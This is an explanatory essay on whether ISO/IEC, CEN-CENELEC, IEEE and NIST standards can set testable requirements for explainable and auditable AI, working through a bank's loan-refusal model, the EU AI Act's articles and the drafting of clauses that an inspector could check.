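# Can international standards bodies write enforceable requirements for explainable and auditable AI?

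## Who writes AI standards and how a standard gains force

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed terms, methods or requirements for a product or an organisation. Committees have written standards for screw threads and lift cables for over a century, and for artificial intelligence since 2018. Two of the properties they want AI systems to have are explainability and auditability. A system is explainable if a given human audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour, and auditable if an independent party can assess it against stated criteria.

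A standard might require that a bank be able to explain why its model refused a loan, and that an auditor be able to examine the model. If the bank's letter to the applicant cites a short credit history and high existing debts, someone would have to find out whether those two facts caused the refusal to judge whether the bank has complied.

With a written rule this would be easy. If the bank's handbook tells staff to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of income, the rule is the reason, and anyone with the applicant's figures can check it. A trained model comes about differently. Developers feed a program the records of many past loans, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers until its predictions fit what happened to those loans. The finished model is that set of numbers. An applicant's data go in, the computer combines them with the numbers, and a score comes out.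 None of the numbers bears the label "debts too high", and the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so that a recent change of address might count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another. An engineer can print out every number and still be unable to tell the applicant why. (Some models are small enough to read, such as a scorecard that adds up a dozen point values. Large language models, with billions of numbers, are at the other extreme.)

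Can an international committee write the bank's duty so that an inspector could catch a bank that breaks it? The answer depends partly on the science of explanation and partly on what these committees are and what authority their texts have.

### The bodies and their voters

The main worldwide committee is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 of them participate fully, 26 observe, and more than 800 experts draft the texts. The national bodies then vote, and an International Standard passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all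 votes cast are against. Each country has one vote, but a small country can rarely send as many people to the drafting meetings as China can.

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021. Its voters are also national standards bodies, but larger countries' votes weigh more. Others take part but cannot vote. The European Commission listed seven of its officials as observers and counsellors to JTC 21 in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Four EU-funded organisations also take part, on behalf of small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, while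 SC 42 had published 44 and was working on 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

It is hard to establish who the experts work for. The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that it holds no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It pointed instead to a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weak because the results are behind a login and an independent expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients, which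 was one of the complaint's concerns. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but asked it to press for more openness, as announced in November (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also writes standards. It puts each one to a ballot of individuals, or in some projects companies, who have signed up to vote on that text. At least 75 percent of them must return a ballot, and 75 percent of those who vote yes or no must approve. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has states as members. Companies can join and contribute to its standards, which it calls Recommendations, but states decide where a text touches on regulation or policy.

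NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not put its documents to a vote, because it is a US government agency and not a membership body. Its staff write a document, invite public comments and publish it. NIST does not represent the United States in SC 42; ANSI, a private organisation, does. NIST's influence comes from companies using its documents. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary, but companies far outside the United States organise their work around it.

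### Kinds of document and kinds of verb

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, which require different levels of agreement. An International Standard must pass the full ballot. A committee can publish a Technical Specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or when it cannot get enough support for a full standard. A TS needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and it must be reviewed within three years. A Technical Report (TR) contains only information, such as a survey of existing methods, and needs a simple majority. The main ISO/IEC document on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, is a Technical Specification.

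CEN and CENELEC use similar labels, with "EN" for a full European Standard and "prEN" for a draft. Their national members must adopt each EN as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. This is why BSI sells EN 18286, discussed below, as BS EN 18286.

Within a document, the verb decides what a reader has to do. The drafting rules of ISO and IEC reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, while "can" only states that something is possible. Three versions of one sentence show the difference:

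- The bank shall tell the applicant the main factors behind a refusal.
- The bank should tell the applicant the main factors behind a refusal.
- The bank can tell the applicant the main factors behind a refusal.

If the bank stays silent, an auditor can record a failure only under the first version. Under the second the bank has ignored advice, and under the third it has done nothing wrong. Even a full International Standard may consist almost entirely of recommendations. SC 42 is preparing one on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105, with "guidance" in its title. A standard therefore requires explainability only if it contains a "shall" sentence to that effect.

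### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Even a "shall" in a standard binds nobody until something outside the text gives it force. It sets out what an organisation must do to claim conformity with the standard, and the organisation is free not to make that claim. The European Commission describes standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based".

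A contract is the simplest way to give a standard force. If a bank's contract for a model requires conformity with a standard, a supplier that departs from the standard breaches the contract. A public authority can impose the same requirement through the conditions of a tender. Legislators can also attach a benefit to a standard without making it compulsory. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gave companies a defence that depends in part on following NIST's framework or a comparable one.

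Courts can also change a standard's status. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to give technical detail to an EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the same court found an overriding public interest in free access to such standards. The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly, arguing that drafts and minutes stay confidential because a text has no legal effect until the Commission has formally endorsed it.

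Trade law pushes states towards international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards where these exist, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. If the regulation follows those standards, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they show otherwise. Other members can enforce this duty. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU over which fish may be sold as sardines, because the EU had not based its rule on the international food standard. However, the agreement covers goods, and it is less clear how far it applies to an AI model that a company offers as an online service.

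Europe also prefers international standards. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets Europe adopt an international standard whole, and the European Commission's guidance on AI standards says that European work relies on international ones where it can. This has proved difficult for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, could meet the Act's quality management requirement. It concluded that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in their overall aims, and it asked for a new European standard. An SC 42 standard on explainability, however good, might well meet the same objection if it is designed around the interests of organisations and the law is concerned with the rights of applicants.

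### The European route, step by step

EN 18286, the new standard on quality management systems for AI providers, was the only AI Act standard to have gained legal effect by late October 2026.

In the EU, legislation is the first step in giving a standard force. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, but legislators have postponed those rules until December 2027.

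Next, the Commission sends a formal request to the standards organisations. It sent one for the AI Act in 2023 and an amended version in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including logging, transparency towards users, human oversight and conformity assessment. Explainability is not a separate area, so any requirement for it must fall under one of the ten. The request also does not cover general-purpose models, such as large language models. The Commission had still issued no request for those models and pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

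JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings and advise on the law but do not write the text. They reviewed every draft in February 2025, and their main complaints included the level of detail of the technical requirements.

A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists EN 18286 at this stage, with a draft dated October 2025. The national members then hold a formal vote, which for EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The formal vote is not always necessary. According to Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure in October 2025 that lets them publish the delayed AI standards directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage.

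Publication of EN 18286 followed in July. The standard did not yet have legal effect, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said, "This standard changes everything." Once the standards organisations publish a text, companies can buy it and follow it. It gains legal effect only when the Commission has assessed it and cited it, which means listing it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

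The assessment uses a checklist agreed by the Commission and CEN-CENELEC. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests must be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance in "an objectively verifiable manner". Requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 does not fit that last criterion well, since a quality management system is a feature of a company. But Article 17 of the Act requires such a system, so the standard could hardly have been about anything else. The criterion on reproducible tests matters more for the bank's refused loan, because a clause on explanations would have to meet it.

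EN 18286 passed and, according to Digital Policy Alert, took effect under the Act on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard was published about three months before it was cited, and people in the field confuse the two events. On 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) credited the standard with a legal effect it would not have until October, while the Parliament's timeline gives October as the date of publication.

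Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard is never delivered or is inadequate, the Commission may write its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to.

Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity, in the European Commission's words, "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". Following the standard remains voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance another way has to make the case itself.

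The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The firm that supplies the bank's model can follow EN 18286 and gain a presumption about its quality management, but not about transparency or logging, because the standards on those were still drafts in October 2026. Suppose the final transparency standard contains the clause "the provider shall ensure that the system's outputs are explainable", and the Commission cites the standard. The supplier attaches a list of reasons to every refusal and claims the presumption. The authority would then have to prove that the reasons are not good enough, and the clause would give it no criterion for judging them.

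## What makes a requirement technically enforceable

A requirement is technically enforceable if a third party can use a reproducible, relevant test to tell compliance from non-compliance. The test is reproducible if two inspectors who run it on the same system reach the same verdict, and relevant if the verdict depends on what the requirement is meant to secure. Technical enforceability is narrower than legal enforceability, which means that somebody has the authority to punish a breach. A court could enforce a clause that says outputs "shall be explainable", because judges regularly rule on vague wording.

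A speed limit is both legally and technically enforceable, while a duty to drive carefully is only legally enforceable. A voluntary standard for screw threads is technically enforceable because anyone can check a thread with a gauge, but it isn't legally enforceable.

A requirement needs more than a numerical measure to be technically enforceable. A program can compute a readability score for a refusal letter by counting its words and syllables, but the score doesn't depend on whether the reasons in the letter are true. The IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems has a similar problem. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the standard as setting out five measurable levels of transparency, with one requirement being a function that gives the user "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity". An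 inspector can activate the function and time its response, but has no agreed way to assess the explanation's content because researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation effective.

### What the Commission checks for

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), guidance for people who draft standards, describes conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It treats the requirement, the method of checking it and the rules for issuing a certificate as separate kinds of text. For the loan model, the requirement might be that the reasons in the letter affected the decision. The method might be to change the facts behind those reasons in the applicant's file and run the model again, and the rules would set out who may do this and how often. This separation lets a committee improve a method without reopening the requirement, but it also lets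 a committee publish what can look like a finished standard without ever writing the method.

The checklist that the Commission applies to harmonised standards should catch such cases, because it requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A requirement that uses terms like "meaningful" or "adequate" fails unless the standard specifies how to judge them. "The provider shall employ staff trained in explanation methods" also fails, because it concerns the firm's competence rather than the product.

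Another criterion is that a standard should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. This is hard to meet because laws use open-ended terms, and a committee may neither copy them nor decide what they mean. It has to supply technical content, but a technical threshold is often also a legal interpretation. For example, a committee that requires 95 percent of explanations to pass a test has decided what share of applicants may lawfully receive a wrong reason. Pouget and Zuhdi report that drafters at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. Two campaign groups, ANEC for consumers and EDRi for digital rights, agree that such decisions belong in the democratic process.

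About a dozen officials, some of them from the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), used this checklist to review the drafts in February 2025. They criticised the level of detail, or "granularity", of the technical requirements and the way the standards fitted together. The Commission gave no examples when it told the Ombudsman about the review, so the complaint about granularity could mean too much detail or too little. Too little is more likely, because a few months earlier the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* had warned that a large number of requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were "overly abstract or open". The brief asked for explicit criteria that providers could follow when building a system and assessors when checking it.

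The checklist is also less strict in practice than on paper. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) bases citation on "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty" that the standard satisfies the law, and officials can attach a notice saying which legal requirements it actually covers. The formal request for the AI standards, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), is even less strict. It requires testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable", and specifications may be based on processes as well as on technology. A transparency standard with no test could therefore pass if its drafters persuaded the Commission that no test was applicable.

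### Requirements on the firm and on the system

A process requirement concerns what an organisation does or documents, and a product requirement concerns what its system does. "The supplier shall review its explanations every six months" is a process requirement, and an inspector can check it by reading the minutes. "The letter shall name no fact that had no effect on the score" is a product requirement, which the inspector can check only by examining the model.

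Process requirements dominate AI standards, and Pouget and Zuhdi explain why. Engineers can check each component of an engine or a conventional program separately, then check the components together. They can't divide a trained model into parts in this way, so committees have concentrated on governance and stayed vague about technical specifications. Process requirements apply to any kind of model and do not go out of date when the technology changes. They can also be exact. IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electronic systems, sorts functions into four levels by the risk that a failure would pose, and lists the measures that developers must take at each level. But a firm can take every measure on such a list and still ship a loan model that gives applicants the wrong reasons.

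The JRC wanted the AI Act standards to focus on the AI system, and noted that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. It also conceded that a general standard may not be able to prescribe measures and thresholds for every system. For accuracy, it proposed that providers choose a measure and that the standard set criteria for an acceptable choice. The European Commission's request similarly calls for standards that require providers to select accuracy measures, declare them and apply them reliably.

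Something similar could work for explanations. A supplier would declare that its system's explanations pass a named test in, say, 90 percent of cases, and an inspector who repeated the test and got 60 percent would show that the declaration was false. The drawback is that the supplier would choose the test. On transparency, the request requires coverage of all the elements of Article 13, the Act's article on the subject, but it doesn't require a declaration of this kind.

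### A test that works

The Commission has written some technical specifications itself, including those for medical tests that detect HIV or SARS-CoV-2. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, these specify how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which results to record and what thresholds the product must reach. A manufacturer and a regulator using the same text should reach the same verdict.

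This is possible because a laboratory can know the right answers in advance. It runs the new product on blood samples whose infection status other methods have already established, then counts the mistakes. The count measures how well the product detects infection, which is the property that matters. A bank has no comparable set of past refusals whose true reasons are known, and for a large trained model it is unclear what form a true reason would take.

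A good test also needs a threshold that somebody can justify. Doctors can describe the consequences of missed infections and false alarms, and regulators can weigh them against each other. For fundamental rights, Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set the thresholds. In their example, a consistent gap of 20 percent between the scores of men and women in a job-evaluation system would prompt an investigation, and the threshold for a system that controls access to medical care might be much lower. A threshold for explanations seems hard to justify, because there is so little evidence of how much harm a wrong reason does to a refused applicant.

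Tests can also be gamed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the laboratory cycle and turned the exhaust controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted many times the legal limit. The instruments were accurate and measured the right gas, but the manufacturer knew what the test would look like. The EU responded by adding tests on public roads. For the loan model, the inspector could similarly pick cases from the bank's real refusals after the letters have gone out.

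Testing a requirement also costs money. The EU's 2011 law on construction products, in *Chapter IV Harmonised Technical Specifications*, requires standards to offer methods less onerous than testing where this does not endanger the accuracy or reliability of the results. Running a loan model again costs almost nothing once the inspector has access to it. Explainability depends on what a human audience understands, so a full test of it would require recruiting a panel of applicants, showing them the letters and asking what they understood, which costs much more.

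### Three clauses for the loan model

Suppose a committee is choosing between three clauses:

- (a) Explanations shall be meaningful.
- (b) The provider shall document its explanation method.
- (c) Changing the inputs named as reasons, within stated limits, shall reverse the refusal in 95% of sampled cases.

An inspector can prove very little under clause (a). Everyone would agree that a letter reading "the system declined your application" is not meaningful, but in less obvious cases two inspectors can disagree in good faith, and the clause gives them no way to settle the matter. The committee could add a comprehension test, for example that eight in ten applicants must be able to say what they would need to change. Inspectors could then reach similar verdicts, but a clear but false explanation would pass. It might even do better than a true one, because the workings of a complicated model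 are hard to explain briefly.

Clause (b) is easy to enforce because an inspector can check whether the supplier has the document and whether its software does what the document describes. The clause is therefore technically enforceable as a duty to keep records, but on its own it is nearly useless as a requirement of explainability. A supplier could comply by picking two reasons at random from a list and documenting that it does this.

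Clause (c) requires the inspector to work with the model. For example, a model might refuse anyone who scores below 600 and, for simplicity, deduct a fixed number of points for each unfavourable fact. One applicant scores 560, having lost 30 points for a short credit history, 25 for high debts and 45 for a recent change of address. The refusal letter names only the credit history and the debts. When the inspector fixes both in the file, the score rises to 615 and the model approves the application, so the letter passes. But the letter doesn't tell the applicant about the change of address, which was the largest deduction. Fixing that alone would have raised the score to 605, enough for approval.

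A second applicant scores 480, having lost 60 points for the history, 50 for the debts and smaller amounts for a dozen other things. The letter again names the history and the debts, and this time they are the two biggest reasons. Fixing both would raise the score to 590, which is still too low for approval, so the letter fails even though it is accurate.

Clause (c) lets an inspector prove whether the named facts, taken together, were enough to change the outcome. This is useful because a letter whose reasons the model ignores would fail, whereas it could pass under (a) and (b). But the inspector cannot catch an omission, and the test depends heavily on the words "within stated limits". If the limits allow an income to be raised from 20,000 euros to 2 million, nearly every refusal might reverse, and the supplier could write "income too low" in every letter. If the limits are tight, more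 of the honest letters fail. Somebody has to choose a limit for each input, and unless the committee can defend those choices, they are arbitrary in the way the checklist forbids.

The 95 percent figure is no better justified. At a bank that refuses 10,000 people a year, the clause would allow 500 letters whose reasons fail the test. It also doesn't specify a sample size. If an inspector draws 100 cases, a supplier whose letters pass at a true rate of exactly 95 percent will fall short nearly four times in ten by chance. The test also depends on the model having a fixed list of inputs. A language model that reads an applicant's emails has no separate input called "debts" for the inspector to change.

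The committee could repair some of this by adding that changing an unnamed fact within the same limits must not reverse the refusal, which would expose the hidden address. It could also cap the number of reasons, so that suppliers cannot name everything. Each repair adds another figure to justify, and the cap could make some honest letters impossible. Still, of the three clauses, only (c) has a test that a supplier can fail for giving reasons that made no difference.

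### The sceptical argument

These difficulties suggest a general argument against including explainability in standards at all. The version below is a reconstruction, and no single author puts it in quite this form.

1. Enforcing a requirement takes a test that separates compliance from non-compliance.
2. A test of explainability must check faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.
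3. No adequate test of faithfulness exists for the models in use.
4. Standards bodies cannot supply what science lacks.
5. Requirements of explainability will therefore be unenforceable, or will bind firms only to procedures.

Premise 3 depends on the evidence about explanation methods, and that evidence is different for small scoring models and large language models. The European Commission's request for the AI standards gives some support to premise 4. The Commission tells the committees to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as what practitioners accept as good practice, and this need not include experimental research. A committee that waits for researchers to agree on a test is arguably doing what the Commission asked. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, some standards organisations have suggested that the EU should not use its product-safety framework if it wants both "subjective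 testing" and a high level of legal certainty.

Premise 1 is false as stated. Courts have enforced duties of reasonable care for well over a century without any laboratory test for care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the tugs would have received weather reports in time to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, and no law required them. The appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

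A judge could deal with the refused loan in the same way. An expert witness runs the model again and shows that the bank would have approved the application without the change of address. The judge then decides whether a letter that left this out gave the applicant the reasons. This doesn't require a test agreed on beforehand, or a pass rate, since the case concerns one letter. Enforcement still requires evidence, which is a weaker condition than premise 1. If no expert can find out why the model refused the application, the side with the burden of proof loses.

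An open duty makes it harder to predict what the law requires. The tug owner learned that it needed radios by losing a lawsuit. Banks under an open duty to explain would learn what counts as an explanation in much the same way, over many years, and courts in different countries might well disagree. Small firms would probably suffer most. Pouget and Zuhdi say that unclear duties in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the resulting compliance costs did disproportionate damage to small and medium-sized companies.

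The reply to premise 1 also helps legislators more than it helps standards bodies. When a statute contains a broadly worded duty, the court decides what it requires. If the same wording appears in a cited standard, the presumption of conformity favours the supplier's reading. "Explanations shall be meaningful" might therefore work tolerably well in a statute but badly in a harmonised standard.

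## What standards and laws mean by explainability

Standards and laws differ in what they mean by explainability. Some require an account of what produced the output, others accept any account the reader can use, and several require only general information about the system. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument assumes that they all require the first kind, a faithful explanation. One way to compare the texts is to ask what a system would have to do to fail each one.

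### Rationales and justifications

Explainability, in TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025, depends on whether a given audience can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A reason can be either a rationale or a justification:

- A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which a decision is based. A rationale for one decision identifies causes that affected the system when it chose that decision.
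- A justification is information sufficient to choose the decision from among the possible outcomes. It comes "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process".

An explanation is the result of expressing a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand.

Suppose the bank replaced its old handbook with a trained model but kept the rule that repayments may not exceed 40 percent of income. The model refuses an applicant mainly because she recently changed address. Her repayments would also come to 43 percent of her income, so the bank writes in its refusal letter that she broke the 40 percent rule. That is true, and under the handbook it is enough for a refusal. The letter therefore contains a justification and counts as an explanation, even if the model never computed the ratio.

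SC 42's earlier definition of explainability was stricter. In ISO/IEC 22989, its 2022 vocabulary standard, the committee defined explainability as the property of expressing "important factors influencing the AI system results", which excludes factors that had no influence. TS 6254 uses that vocabulary for many other terms but has its own, wider definition of explainability. The wider definition was not a late drafting error, since the definitions of rationale, justification and explanation were the same in the draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025.

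The committee chose a broad definition because it wanted one umbrella term for a field that uses "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently, and because different readers want different things. A developer who wants to fix a system needs to know about its inner workings, which a loan applicant may find incomprehensible. According to ISO/IEC, an explanation for the applicant can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to those workings by picking out the inputs she can change. This is sensible advice for designing a letter, but it would also excuse the letter in the previous section, which named the credit history and the debts but left out the change of address, because the applicant can't undo a move.

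Of the definitions, "behavioural accuracy" comes closest to a test. It is the fit between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes. An inspector could apply the 40 percent rule to a thousand past applications and count how often it gives the same answer as the model. If the model approved a third of the people above 40 percent, the rule describes its behaviour poorly. But the definition sets no pass mark, and a high score would not prove that the model uses the rule. If people who have just moved also tend to have high repayments, the rule could predict most refusals even though the model was basing them on recent moves.

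TS 6254 is a guidance document, so no system can fail it. It describes explanation methods and advises on when they apply. It contains a taxonomy of the methods' properties, a long catalogue of the methods and an annex on their limitations, with headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. The introduction nevertheless says that organisations can use the catalogue to comply with regulatory requirements. If a legislator adopted the document's definition of explainability as a requirement, a system would fail if its audience could not follow the reasons it gave, or if those reasons neither affected the decision nor would have been enough to produce it. A reason that played no part in the decision could still pass if it would have been enough to produce it. Disclosing the model's parameters would fail, because a structure of millions of parameters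 is not usually intelligible.

### Standards on transparency

TS 6254 expressly excludes transparency from explainability. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a system as transparent if appropriate information about it is made available to the relevant stakeholders. When SC 42 carried this definition over into TS 6254, it changed "made available" to "communicated". This is a small improvement for applicants, because a bank could make information available by posting a notice on an obscure web page, which would hardly count as communicating it.

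The information can concern the system's performance, limitations, design choices or data sources, but it need not concern any particular decision. A bank could tell applicants how it tested the model, how often the model is wrong and where the training data came from, without telling those it refused why it refused them. An inspector needs to know which information is "appropriate" to determine whether a supplier has failed to provide it, and the definition leaves that for others to decide. A note to the definition adds that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements, which gives the supplier an argument for withholding information.

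The transparency taxonomy, 12792, supplies some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC (2025) issued it as a full International Standard, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as an EN. It sorts possible disclosures by whether they concern the system's context, the system as a whole, its models or its data sets. An inspector could use it as a checklist and record which items a supplier has left blank. But an item is compulsory only if a law, a contract or another standard requires it.

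The IEEE went further in its 2021 standard 7001, which has five measurable levels. It grades transparency separately for several audiences, including users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses, on a scale that starts at zero for no transparency. *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021), by Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, and colleagues, gives the standard's working definition, which requires the information passed to a stakeholder to be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. A justification under TS 6254 does not have to meet the first two conditions.

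The graded requirements do not fully meet this definition. Level 3 for users is the brief explanation on request, which an inspector can time but not judge. At level 4, the user can ask what the system would do in a given situation. An inspector can ask the same question, then create the situation and see whether the answer was right. With a loan model at level 4, an applicant could find out what the decision would be if her debts were 5,000 euros lower, and anyone with access to the model could check the answer by running it. Still, a system fails IEEE 7001 only if it misses a level that somebody has chosen for it, and the IEEE left that choice to organisations and regulators.

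### NIST's four principles

NIST separated the ideas that the ISO/IEC definition runs together. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues at the institute proposed that an explainable system should do the following:

1. *Explanation*: it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand them.
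3. *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
4. *Knowledge limits*: it operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the first two principles by giving clear but false reasons, which the third principle is meant to rule out. They distinguish this principle from the accuracy of the decision. A model can correctly predict who will repay a loan but give a false account of how it reached that prediction, and it can also accurately explain a bad decision. Established measures exist for the accuracy of decisions, but they wrote that researchers were still developing measures for the accuracy of explanations.

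The fourth principle is the easiest to turn into a test, though it gets the least attention. In one of the report's examples, a system built to recognise bird species is shown a picture of an apple and should answer that it can find no bird. An inspector of the loan model could likewise submit applications unlike anything in the training data, such as those from people paid entirely in a foreign currency, and count how often the model returns a confident score. That test would show whether the model abstains when it should, but not why it refused any applicant.

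NIST's principles are voluntary and set no thresholds. They are useful to a standards committee because it can require one principle without the others, and so has to decide whether explanations must be accurate or only clear.

### Articles 13 and 14 and the drafts beneath them

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions for use that cover, "where applicable", the system's capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

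A person can interpret an output without knowing what caused it. A loan officer who sees a score of 560 can interpret it correctly if she knows that about one in twelve applicants with that score defaults, that the cut-off is 600, and that scores for the self-employed are less reliable. She can do this without knowing why this applicant got 560. On a narrow reading, the article requires only this kind of interpretation. An inspector could test for it by giving the instructions to a group of loan officers and asking them what various scores mean, and the system would fail if they got it wrong. On a wider reading, officers cannot use a score appropriately unless they know what drove it. The article's wording supports either reading, and "where applicable" lets a supplier argue that a system with no explanation function has nothing to describe.

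Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The word "correctly" implies that an output has a right interpretation. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as an aid, but only those that are available.

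JTC 21 is supposed to work out the detail of these articles, and it has had trouble deciding how to divide the subject. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, still referred to a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026 the committee had moved transparency and human oversight into a part 3, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry. Logging, which belongs with the audit of records, stayed in part 1.

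Part 2, on transparency, matters most for Article 13, but it is late. Portail Qualité listed it as under development in 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector. That scope does not mention explanations.

Part 3, on human oversight, has reached public enquiry. The British draft for comment is dated 30 July 2026 in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German enquiry ran until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. DIN's published contents list includes a clause on the "interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", divided into support for the people assigned to oversee the system and training material for them. The clause takes up about a page of a draft of nearly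 thirty, while the requirements for remote biometric identification take up more than two. Length is a crude measure, but a page leaves little room for a test procedure with samples and pass marks.

Other clauses of the draft are easier to inspect. The draft sets functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and an inspector can test a reversal by attempting one. A separate clause covers testing for automation bias. A tester could plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the officers catch. That would measure something an explanation is meant to achieve, without anyone having to judge the explanation's content. Officers might catch the errors for reasons unrelated to the interpretation tools, so the test would need a comparison group working without those tools.

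### The right of the person refused

The applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, since Articles 13 and 14 give her no rights directly. Article 86 applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

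The bank would clearly fail Article 86 by refusing to answer or by hiding its use of a model. It is less certain how much the bank must explain. A letter stating "The model's score was 560 and our minimum is 600" gives the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but nothing the applicant could dispute. According to the Act's recitals, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which suggests that the bank has to provide more. Article 86 is outside the ten areas in which the Commission asked for harmonised standards, so a bank will get no presumption of conformity for its letters, however closely its supplier follows part 2. The bank still depends on the supplier for the facts in those letters.

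Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For fully automated decisions, the GDPR provides it in Article 15, which lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), a review of EU, US and UK policy documents, criticised this wording for setting no baseline for the type or sufficiency of an explanation, and called the remedy an illusion. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice supplied part of that baseline.

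The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found the customer not creditworthy. The customer asked for the logic behind the check. The Vienna court that referred the case noted that the information provided indicated a particularly good credit standing, which contradicted the result. The information was readable, but it cannot have explained why the agency's system had marked the customer down.

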